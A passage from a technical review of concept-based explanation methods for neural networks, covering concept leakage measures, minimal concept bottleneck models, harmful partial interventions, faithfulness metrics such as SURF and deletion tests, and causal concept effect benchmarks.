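where ĉᵢ is the score, cᵢ the true concept label and y the task label. It is positive if the score says more about the task than the concept does. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Parisini and colleagues average each score over the concept set. In one test, they compared two CBMs with perfect concept and task accuracy on drawings of 3D shapes. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. The CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the second model, but the OIS varied too much between repeated measurements to separate the two.

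Across eight data settings, the correlation between leakage and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the CTL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the OIS. For hard CBMs, which pass only yes-or-no answers to a separately trained final layer, the CTL and ICL were also close to zero, but the OIS was not. Parisini and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of leakage by construction. The duck example shows how ordinary mistakes in the concept scores can make the OIS positive for such a model.

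Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the scores add once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

One way to estimate leakage is to compare two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts alone and one that also uses the model's concept scores. The estimate is the difference between their average log losses. On synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimate generally fell when the leakage did, but the result depended on the type of classifier. Gradient-boosted trees were the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates, although the true amount of leaked information can't be negative.

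For a single concept, the chain rule for mutual information links the two approaches:

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(ĉ; y | c) − I(c; y | ĉ)

The left side is the numerator of the CTL. The right side is the measure of Makonnen and colleagues minus the information about the label that is in the concept but missing from the score. A score that loses as much information as it leaks therefore gets a CTL of 0, and an inaccurate score can leak a lot and still get a low CTL.

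The duck model passes on both measures. The feet carry 1 bit of information about the species and the score carries only 0.72, so the CTL is 0. I(score; species | feet) is also 0, because the feet already determine the species.

But the score also contains information about whether a duck is on water, which the feet do not. It provides 0.28 bits out of the 1 bit of uncertainty about water. This is leakage in the ordinary sense, but the CTL and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues do not detect it because it adds no information about the species.

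### What gets through the bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues test for this kind of information by taking a factor outside the concept set and measuring how much the model's concept representation reduces uncertainty about it, beyond what the true concepts reveal. For water in the duck example, the reduction would be 28%, but someone would have to suspect that the representation carries information about water and label the water.

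They also propose a remedy, the minimal CBM. It adds a penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent, so the score carries less other information. The table shows results for two datasets. Shapes3D consists of computer-drawn scenes. The task was to name an object's shape, and they left the colours of the floor and wall out of the concept set. For CUB they used 12 groups of attributes as concepts and held back the other 15. "Leaked" is the average reduction in uncertainty about the factors they left out.

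| Model | Shapes3D: leaked | Shapes3D: task accuracy | CUB: leaked | CUB: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| CBM | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| CEM | 15.8% | 100% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

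On the CUB bird photographs, a CBM holds as much information about the missing attributes as a network trained without concept labels. Concept accuracy does not reveal the differences between models. It was 100% for every concept-based model on Shapes3D, and on CUB the strong penalty lowered it by only half a percentage point compared with a CBM.

The weak penalty on Shapes3D removed most of the measured leakage, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. The concepts alone seem to support only about 30% accuracy, so the scores must still have carried information that determines the shape. Leakage can therefore be important even when little of it is measured for the labelled factors.

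Factors irrelevant to the task also leak into the representation. On Shapes3D, scene orientation was irrelevant to the answer, but a CBM's representation removed 21% of the uncertainty about it and a CEM's removed 41%. All three minimal CBMs reduced this to zero.

The OIS had a rank correlation of between 0.66 and 0.90 with the leakage measured by Almudévar and colleagues on five datasets. It did worse in the tests by Parisini and colleagues.

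### The need for leakage

The strong penalty reduced accuracy by four points on the birds and 70 on the shapes. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because the lost accuracy came from information that the concepts do not name. Most writers on the subject share their view that leakage is simply bad. They argue that because the final layer of a leaky model uses information outside the named concepts, someone who reads the scores cannot follow how the model reached its output, and correcting a score may change more than the concept.

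Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also alters the hidden information, and the recommendation may change for no medical reason.

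Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage happens and can do harm, but denies that it is always harmful. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, meaning that even perfectly labelled concepts do not determine the answer, because labels are expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will require. A model confined to an incomplete set loses accuracy, as the independent CBM did with its 47.6%. On this argument, a model needs some leakage to be usable.

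Parisini and colleagues found that removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 types of model they compared, which supports the first half of the argument. However, they draw the opposite conclusion, that a task is unsuitable for a concept-based model if no further concepts are available. Their experiments cannot settle this, because suitability depends on what the model is for. In the biopsy example, a leak-free model would recommend the wrong treatment for some patients whose cancer has spread, while a leaky one might recommend the right treatment but leave the main reason out of its explanation.

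Leakage also has causes other than incomplete concept sets. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine model types when the final layer was linear and the task was not, even though the concepts determined the answer. The network had apparently encoded the missing non-linear steps in the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument does not justify tolerating this kind of leakage, which a more flexible final layer might avoid.

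### Following the model's reasoning

Critics say leaky models are uninterpretable, but Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this claim is often unfalsifiable because the field has no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability. On its usual proxies, a leaky model can score about as well as a leak-free one. The hybrid CBM that identified 73.3% of the birds had a mean concept AUROC of 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for the independent CBM.

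Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs to the final layer that had the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, and a hybrid CBM without the special training described below shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM.

These results are weaker than they look. Equal AUROC is poor evidence about leakage, since Parisini and colleagues found large differences in leakage between models whose concept scores were identical on every standard metric. A list of the five largest weights can also omit 500 unnamed activations whose small weights add up to a large effect. These activations are the most likely source of the hybrid's extra 26 points of accuracy.

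The charge can also mean that the named scores do not determine the output. This is easy to test, because completeness measures how far they do. The hybrid model's completeness was roughly 0.65.

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that an incomplete concept set cannot fully explain a leak-free model's predictions either. This is true if the explanation is meant to show why the bird belongs to its species. But if it is meant to show why the model gave its answer, the leak-free model has the advantage, because its answer follows from the concept scores even when the answer is wrong. A partial explanation may still be useful, as Espinosa Zarlenga says, provided the user knows it is partial.

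### Correcting the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Both are defined for a representation that splits into a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when a user corrects concept i, and a residual R, which holds everything else. Sufficiency requires the residual to contain all the information about the label Y that the input X has and the concepts C lack: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Localisation requires C̄ᵢ to contain the information about the label that concept i adds to the other concepts: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all concepts except i.

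To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, L_int, which is the model's error on the label after all the concepts have received their true values. At that point the final layer has C and R to work with, and the lowest average log loss it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data determine H(Y | C), so lowering the loss means raising I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. Lowering the loss does not guarantee localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value in place is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere.

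Leakage does not have to make corrections useless. Several leaky models with 22 bird concepts, including the large hybrid CBM, hardly improved when they received correct concept values, but corrections did raise their accuracy once L_int was added. The term even worked on an ordinary network in which Espinosa Zarlenga had assigned 22 neurons to the concepts without training them to predict anything. Those neurons ended up predicting their concepts with a mean AUROC of 81%.

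Improvement after a correction does not prove that the model uses the concept as a person would. In a CEM, a correction selects whichever of the concept's two vectors matches the truth. Parisini and colleagues found that in CEMs trained on CUB and on one synthetic dataset, the matching vector contained more information about the label than the other one. In such a model, a correction can help because it gives the model extra information about the label, whatever the concept means. This objection does not apply to the hybrid CBM, where a correction changes only one number.

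*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., October 2026) proves that a correction can increase the expected squared error by an arbitrarily large amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

A variation on the duck model shows how this can happen. It adds one unnamed activation that is 1 for the five photographs where the "webbed feet" score is wrong and 0 for the rest, and the final layer reverses its answer whenever this activation is 1. The model is now right about all 100 photographs. Sufficiency holds because whether a bird has webbed feet determines its species, and localisation nearly holds because the score contributes 0.998 bits where the true concept would contribute 1. If a user corrects the five wrong scores, the unnamed activation stays at 1, so the final layer still reverses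 its answer and the model gets all five birds wrong.

L_int would penalise this model, because the errors appear once every concept is correct. But it does not limit the error when the user has corrected only some of the concepts, which is how people would normally use a model with dozens or hundreds of them. Verghese and colleagues therefore add another term, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that increases the error.

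They tested both terms on hybrid CBMs for CUB, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. They call an order harmful if the average loss at any point along it is higher than before the first correction.

| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Worst increase along the way (mean) | Harmful orders | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
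| L_int and L_mono | not reported | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

Without either term, correcting everything raised the loss by 0.0198 on average, and task accuracy was 77.9%. L_int made a full set of corrections safe, but in nine out of ten orders of correction there was still a stage at which the user would have done better to make no corrections. With L_mono this was true of about half the orders, although the increases in loss were tiny. Corrections also did more harm when the concept set left out more information about the species, and Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary for such sets.

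The extra terms made the models safer to correct but somewhat less accurate about the concepts themselves. The mean squared error of the concept scores was 0.141 without the terms, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both.

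## Faithfulness to the model's computation

A set of concept scores can contain everything needed to predict a model's output even if the explanation is wrong about how the model uses them. Suppose the duck model ignores feathers, but its explanation lists "brown feathers" as a second concept, with an importance of 0.9, and gives "webbed feet" an importance of 0.1. Completeness is still 1, because its formula doesn't include the stated importances. But a reader who weights the scores by these importances and adds them up would predict "duck" for every brown bird and "sparrow" for every other bird.

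Measures of faithfulness are meant to catch this. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness through a surrogate, a simpler function s that takes the explanation E(x) of an input x and rebuilds the model's output f(x) from it:

faithfulness error = average over x of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

Here d is a distance between the two outputs. A perfectly faithful explanation would let the surrogate reproduce the model's output for every input, though in practice researchers average over test photographs. The result depends not only on the explanation but also on s and d, which researchers disagree about.

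For a plain CBM, the final layer can serve as the surrogate, so the error is zero as long as the user sees its weights. Concepts extracted from a trained network are harder to test. As *FaCT* (2025) points out, the network does not use these concepts directly to make its prediction, so researchers have to estimate how important they are.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to a person. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) extracted concepts for the class "rabbit" using CRAFT and a new variant of it, also called FACE. CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. The fact that people might well point to the head is no evidence that the network relies on it. For "grey hair", FACE's top concept was facial features, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the model uses these. Their evidence comes largely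 from deletion tests.

### Removing concepts one by one

A deletion test removes concepts and records how the output changes. CRAFT approximates a photograph's activations by uWᵀ, with one entry of u per concept. The tester ranks the concepts by their estimated importance and sets the top concept's entry to zero. The tester then rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network on them and records the output for the class being explained. These steps are repeated with the second concept also set to zero, then the third, until none are left. If the ranking is right, the output should fall sharply within the first few deletions.

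*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* reports the area under this curve, so lower is better, while Bhusal and colleagues report the area above an accuracy curve, so higher is better. On ten ImageNet classes, they measured deletion scores of 0.484 for ICE, an earlier method that also factorises activations, 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.891 for FACE. An insertion test instead starts with every entry at zero and puts concepts back.

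At the last layer, the output for a class is a weighted sum of the activations, so the effect of a deletion is easy to work out:

y = Σᵢ uᵢ (vᵢ · w) + b

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, and w and b are the weights and the constant for the class. Zeroing concept i lowers y by uᵢ(vᵢ · w), whichever other concepts have already been zeroed. The best order for zeroing concepts is therefore from the largest contribution to the smallest, and *A Holistic Approach* proves that four common importance methods produce this order. A perfect score at this layer shows that the importances are in the right order, but not that their sizes are correct. For example, importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 get the same score as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

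The test also starts from reconstructed activations, and reconstruction can change the model's prediction before the tester deletes anything. Bhusal and colleagues took photographs that a ResNet-34 network had classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. Accuracy fell to 40% for the class "train". For "English springer", the top label stayed the same, but the class probabilities shifted considerably.

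A small reconstruction error can still change the model's predictions substantially, because the effect depends on how strongly the final weights amplify the error. On ImageNet, ICE had the lowest squared error of the three methods (0.296) but the highest KL divergence (0.359), which measures how far the rebuilt predictions' probability distribution is from the original. FACE had a higher squared error than ICE (0.497) but a lower divergence (0.220).

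FACE does well on divergence because it minimises it during the factorisation. This gives a guarantee, through Pinsker's inequality, on the total probability that sits on the wrong classes:

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ| ≤ √(KL/2)

where pᵢ and p̂ᵢ are the original and rebuilt probabilities of class i. At a divergence of 0.220 the limit is 0.33, so a third of the probability could still be in the wrong place.

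### What to put in a concept's place

One of Kumar and Ahuja's two objections to deletion tests is that nobody knows how to delete a concept. The replacement value should remove the concept entirely without changing any others, and zero may do neither. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is absent. Alternatives include the concept's average value, its value on a different input, and the constant that least reduces the model's performance.

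Replacing a concept's score with its average instead of zero can reverse a ranking of concepts by importance. Suppose concept A has a weight of 5 and scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, while concept B has a weight of 3 and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting A to zero changes the output by at least 4, and setting B to zero changes it by at most 3. Setting each to its average instead changes the output by at most 0.5 for A and up to 1.5 for B. The test with zeros measures how much a concept adds to the output, while the test with averages measures how much it accounts for differences between photographs. Both measures are reasonable, but explanations that list "importance" rarely specify which one they use.

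Neither zeros nor averages are always the less damaging replacement. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than averages in image networks trained on a dataset of small photographs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zeros did too much damage in a language model, so more of the model's components had to be kept to maintain its performance.

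### Activations the network never produces

A deletion can also create activations unlike any that a real photograph produces, so the network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that editing one coordinate at a time can easily move activations outside their natural distribution. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. They prove that the same can happen with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also measured the shift for three common techniques, including SAE reconstruction, and all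 three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer's weights multiply the change to zero, the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call others pernicious because they activate pathways that natural inputs never use. A test can then give the result the explanation predicts, but for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models to test whether anyone could detect them. The added units stayed at zero for every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but they could fire when an edit pushed activations outside their usual range. Liu and Chen then edited the activations to change, for example, which pronoun the model would produce. They switched the planted units off to find out which edits had worked only because of those units.

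Liu and Chen tested for false successes by forcing units after the edit back into their natural range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Measuring the distance from an edited activation to the nearest natural one worked less well. On the pronoun task, it identified the false successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

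In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful edits of one restricted kind depended on it in a grammar task. These experiments show that a tester can't rule out the problem by checking that the edited activations look normal. They don't give an error rate for concept deletion in image classifiers, because they swap information between prompts in language models.

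### A different measure for every method

Kumar and Ahuja compared how earlier papers had tested methods that discover concepts without labels. These methods include ACE, CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP, CDISCO and MCD. CDISCO takes concepts from a singular value decomposition of the activations, and MCD represents each concept by a subspace with several dimensions instead of a single direction. HU-MCD adds an image-segmentation model to MCD to make the concepts easier to recognise.

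| Method | What the test does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | paints the concept's pixels grey | class accuracy |
| MCD | fills the pixels in from their surroundings | class accuracy |
| HU-MCD | masks the pixels inside the network | class accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | paints the pixels grey | number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | zeroes the weights linked to the concept | class accuracy |
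| CRAFT | zeroes the concept score and rebuilds the activations | output for the class |
| ICE | rebuilds the activations from all the scores | error in the output for the correct class; agreement on the top class |
| ConceptSHAP | trains a small network to rebuild the activations | accuracy relative to the model's |

These tests all differ, so good results for different methods are not comparable. The last two tests use surrogates instead of deletions. ConceptSHAP's test reuses the completeness score.

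Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for a surrogate measure. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the mental calculation a reader uses to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should use every part of the explanation, including the importances. The distance should cover the outputs for all classes, not only the predicted or correct one. The measures from ICE and ConceptSHAP meet none of these requirements. Both rebuild the activations and then run the original final layer on them, which is more than a reader can do, and neither uses the importances.

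### SURF

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), copies the form of a network's final layer. The model's output for class i is the dot product of the activations h with a weight vector fᵢ, plus a constant. We can rewrite the dot product as

h · fᵢ = ‖fᵢ‖ × (h · fᵢ/‖fᵢ‖)

The second factor is like a concept score, since it measures how far the activations point in a certain direction. The length ‖fᵢ‖ is like an importance. SURF therefore rebuilds the output as

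ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ zᵢₖ

where zᵢₖ is the score of the k-th concept for class i and αᵢₖ is its stated importance. There is nothing to train.

SURF measures two errors. The logit error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all photographs and classes, where the logits yᵢ are the network's raw outputs. The probability error is the average over photographs of

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where the p's are the probabilities computed from the logits. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two predictions equal. If the model gives "duck" 95% and "sparrow" 5%, and the surrogate gives 55% and 45%, they agree on the top class but the probability error is 0.40.

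The logit error and the probability error compensate for each other's weaknesses. Logits have no fixed scale, so a logit error of 2 may be large for one network and small for another. The probability error is comparable across networks but depends mostly on the leading class. It also doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount, so if every rebuilt logit is 3 too high, the logit error is 3 and the probability error is 0.

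These requirements conflict, though. With five concepts for each of 101 classes, the surrogate uses 505 scores and 505 importances. The arithmetic is simple, but there is too much of it to do mentally to find out why a photograph got the label "duck".

### Random explanations

An explanation's faithfulness score should get worse as the explanation becomes more random. To check this, Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object and gave each class a single concept. They took the concept directions and importances for the "perfect" explanation directly from the model's final layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and finally randomised the directions too. Top-1 agreement is the share of photographs for which the surrogate and the model choose the same class.

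| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, top-1 agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP, top-1 agreement | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF, top-1 agreement | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure gives random importances a perfect score because it never uses them. ConceptSHAP's measure scores a meaningless explanation far above a perfect one. As with completeness, a trained network can recover a lot from random directions.

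The 9.0% for the perfect explanation is probably a failure of training. The surrogate uses one small network to turn each class's score into activations. This network could get every logit right by multiplying the score by a fixed vector whose dot product with each fᵢ is ‖fᵢ‖, but it did not learn to do so. Such a vector exists as long as the 101 weight vectors are linearly independent, which is nearly certain in 2,048 dimensions. This is another reason to be wary of trained surrogates, since a poor result may come from the training and not from the explanation.

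SURF's scores get worse as explanations get worse, as they should. Its top-1 agreement barely falls when the importances are random, which supports measuring errors on all classes. But the check is easy to pass, because the perfect explanation is the model's linear layer written in SURF's own notation, so SURF was bound to reproduce it exactly. The probability error is also nearly the same for an explanation with the right concepts and wrong importances (0.862) as for one in which everything is wrong (0.883).

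### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The SAE learned 505 concepts shared among all classes, and five of them could be active at once.

| Method | Top-1 agreement | Probability error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
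| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |

Five of the seven methods pick the model's top class at least 90% of the time, but even the best method puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes (an error of 0.195). Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. However, SURF has no cut-off for "faithful", so the comparison between methods is more informative than this conclusion.

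The SAE also had the lowest errors on two other networks, though its probability error ranged from 0.226 on InceptionV3 to 0.567 on VGG11. On VGG11 it agreed with the model's top class only 62.4% of the time. CRAFT's agreement fell to 51.0% on VGG11 and 8.4% on InceptionV3. On an age-estimation task using face photographs, the SAE's surrogate differed from the model by 3.67 years on average, while the model itself was wrong by 5.14 years.

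SURF and the deletion tests may rank methods differently. CRAFT easily beat ICE on deletion in the experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, but its probability error under SURF is much higher than ICE's. This is only weak evidence, because the two comparisons used different networks and photographs.

### Importances as weights

CRAFT reaches 90.6% top-1 agreement, but its probability error of 0.878 is about as bad as that of a random explanation. This may be partly because SURF treats importances as weights, while CRAFT's are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. Fel and colleagues estimate them by randomly scaling the concept scores up and down and measuring how much of the variation in the output involves each concept. A Sobol index is always between 0 and 1, however large the model's outputs are.

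If the importances are too small, the rebuilt logits are too close together, and the surrogate spreads its probability almost evenly over the 101 classes. The error would then be about 0.88 if the model gives its first choice a probability of about 0.89. The randomisation check produced much the same pattern with correct concepts and importances between 0 and 1. Scale cannot be the only problem, because the rank correlation between CRAFT's rebuilt logits and the real ones is only 0.068, and multiplying all the importances by a constant would not change that.

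On photographs of faces, where the model decides whether each of a list of attributes is present, CRAFT's surrogate agreed with the model only 19.6% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because CRAFT's importances and concept scores are never negative, so the sum of scores times importances can only push the answer towards "present". If most attributes are absent from most faces, a surrogate that answered "present" nearly every time would agree with the model this rarely.

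MCD had an advantage here because Kumar and Ahuja set its importances to the dot products of the model's weight vector with the concept directions, which are exactly the numbers a linear surrogate needs. The gap between MCD and CRAFT may therefore reflect the units of their importances as well as the quality of their concepts. CRAFT presents its importances as measures of influence, but a user who took them for weights and added them up would be misled, because they do not sum to the output.

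Kumar and Ahuja offer a different explanation for most of the errors. All the methods except ConceptSHAP and the SAE look for a class's concepts only in photographs of that class. To reconstruct all the model's outputs for a photograph of a duck, SURF also has to score the photograph on the concepts for "piano", which the method learned only from pianos. Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. A method meant only to show what matters within the class "duck" need not predict the output for "piano". But the model answers "duck" because that output is the highest, so explaining the "duck" output alone leaves out part of the decision.

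### More concepts

Adding concepts to an explanation does not always make it more faithful, and it can make the explanation harder to take in, since people can keep only a few items in mind at once. Earlier papers chose the number of concepts arbitrarily, for example 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. When Kumar and Ahuja increased it, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly on SURF or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, and the point where they level off is a natural choice for the number of concepts.

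Bhusal and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they evaluated FACE with deletion and insertion tests. On two of their three datasets, the scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then flattened.

In an earlier study, *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) removed concepts from 500 photographs in order of importance and reported that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD. On SURF, this holds only when both methods use few concepts, and MCD is more faithful when they use more.

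### Same output, different computation

SURF applies only to the final linear layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. At earlier layers, concepts affect outputs nonlinearly, so a linear surrogate could fail even if the explanation were right. This restriction limits their case against deletion tests. After a deletion at the final layer, the model performs only one known multiplication, so the deletion cannot activate a hidden pathway. Unnatural activations are most dangerous at earlier layers, where SURF cannot replace deletion tests.

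A surrogate can also match every output without describing how the model produces them. Suppose two activations, a and b, are equal for every test photograph, and the model returns a as its output. An explanation that attributes the output to b, with an importance of 1, has a SURF error of zero. Setting b to zero in the network would reveal the mistake, because the output would not change. Deletion tests such as this one have faults, but they can detect a kind of error that surrogates can't.

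The duck model passes both kinds of test. A surrogate that answers "duck" when the "webbed feet" score is 1 and "sparrow" when it is 0 matches the model on all 100 photographs. Setting the score to 0 changes all 51 "duck" answers to "sparrow". But both tests start from the score and measure only whether the output depends on it, so renaming the concept from "webbed feet" to "water" would not change either result.

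Mistakes in the training labels can produce a misnamed score like this one. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) works out when it is safe to train concept scores on substitute labels, such as those from another model. The labels can contain errors as long as these are uncorrelated with the features the network has learned. If someone labelled the 100 birds with a water detector, all three false "webbed feet" labels would fall on sparrows on water. If the network has a feature that responds to water, those errors are correlated with it and the condition fails.

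## Causal effects and human corrections

Editing the photographs instead of the concept scores can show that the duck model ignores feet. Suppose we give all 50 ducks sparrow feet and all 50 sparrows duck feet, leave the rest of each picture unchanged, and find that the model's output stays the same for all 100 pictures.

Researchers call this "intervening on a concept", but they use the same phrase for two other changes.

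| What changes | Example in the duck model | Outputs that change |
|---|---|---|
| The concept in the input | swap the feet in every photograph | 0 of 100 |
| The internal representation | set every "webbed feet" score to 0 | 51 of 100 |
| A wrong concept score | replace the 5 wrong scores with the true values | 5 of 100 |

The third change raises accuracy from 95% to 100%. In a CBM it is a special case of the second, because the score is part of the representation. An analyst can set a score to any value to see whether the output depends on it, while a user correcting a score supplies the true value to get a better answer. *Measuring What Matters* calls editing the input "manipulation" and correcting a score "confirmation".

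### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is the image and E is an average over images. The "do" means that someone sets the concept by hand and leaves everything else that went into the image unchanged. Without the "do", the formula would compare photographs that happen to show the concept with photographs that don't. The duck model labels 96% of the birds with webbed feet "duck" and 6% of the others, a difference of 0.90, but the causal effect of the feet is 0.

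The difference arises because webbed feet and water are confounded, meaning they occur together in the data. Goyal and colleagues show that confounding can also make a CAV misleading. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars but only 10% of the vertical ones were red. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's output, so the causal effect of colour was 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

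Recolouring a drawn bar is easy, but it is hard to replace a male doctor in a photograph with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Statistical adjustment would require knowing every confounder, which Goyal and colleagues consider hopeless for natural images. They instead use an image generator to produce pairs of pictures that should differ only in the concept. But the generator is also trained on confounded pictures. If it were trained on the 100 bird photographs and used to add webbed feet, it might well add a pond too, and the feet would then seem to have a large effect.

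Even with a perfect editor, we would have to decide what changing "only that concept" means. If we make a face older, keeping the hair brown measures the direct effect of age, while letting it turn grey measures the total effect. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the classifier with a mapping from concepts to images and a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. The explanation then depends on assumptions about the world as well as on the classifier.

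### Reviews edited by people

For text, people can do the editing. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. For each edit, the individual causal concept effect is the model's output for the edited text minus its output for the original, and an explanation method has to predict this difference.

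A concept's effect on a model can differ from its effect on people. Changing the service from bad to good raised readers' overall ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the prediction of a BERT language model by 1.42 stars. A faithful explanation of the model should report the 1.42-star effect.

Most explanation methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another original review whose aspect ratings match those the edited text would have, runs the model on it, and takes the difference between the model's outputs on the two reviews.

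### Texts generated from a causal model

CEBaB has short texts and only four concepts, and its edits reflect how crowdworkers imagine a changed review. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the crowdworkers with a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculates each concept from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. Its three datasets contain interviews with nurses, for predicting workplace violence; medical forum posts, for predicting a disease; and personal statements by job applicants, for predicting the applicants' quality.

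In the nurse data, for example, age and length of service each have three levels (0, 1 and 2), and the equation for length of service is

service = round(0.8 × age + noise), limited to the range 0 to 2

For example, for a nurse aged 34 to 44 (level 1) with a noise value of 0.1, the result is 0.9, which rounds to 1, or 10 to 19 years of service. GPT-4o then writes the interview from the concept values, a persona and a template. It runs at temperature zero, so the same instructions should always produce the same text.

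Creating the counterfactual takes three steps. Abduction keeps the original noise values, persona and template. Action changes the target concept, for example by raising the nurse's age to level 2. Prediction recalculates everything that depends on that concept, so length of service becomes round(1.7) = 2, or 20 to 25 years, and the nurse's licence and seniority may change too. GPT-4o then writes a new interview. The difference between the model's outputs for the two texts is the total effect of age, including its effect through length of service.

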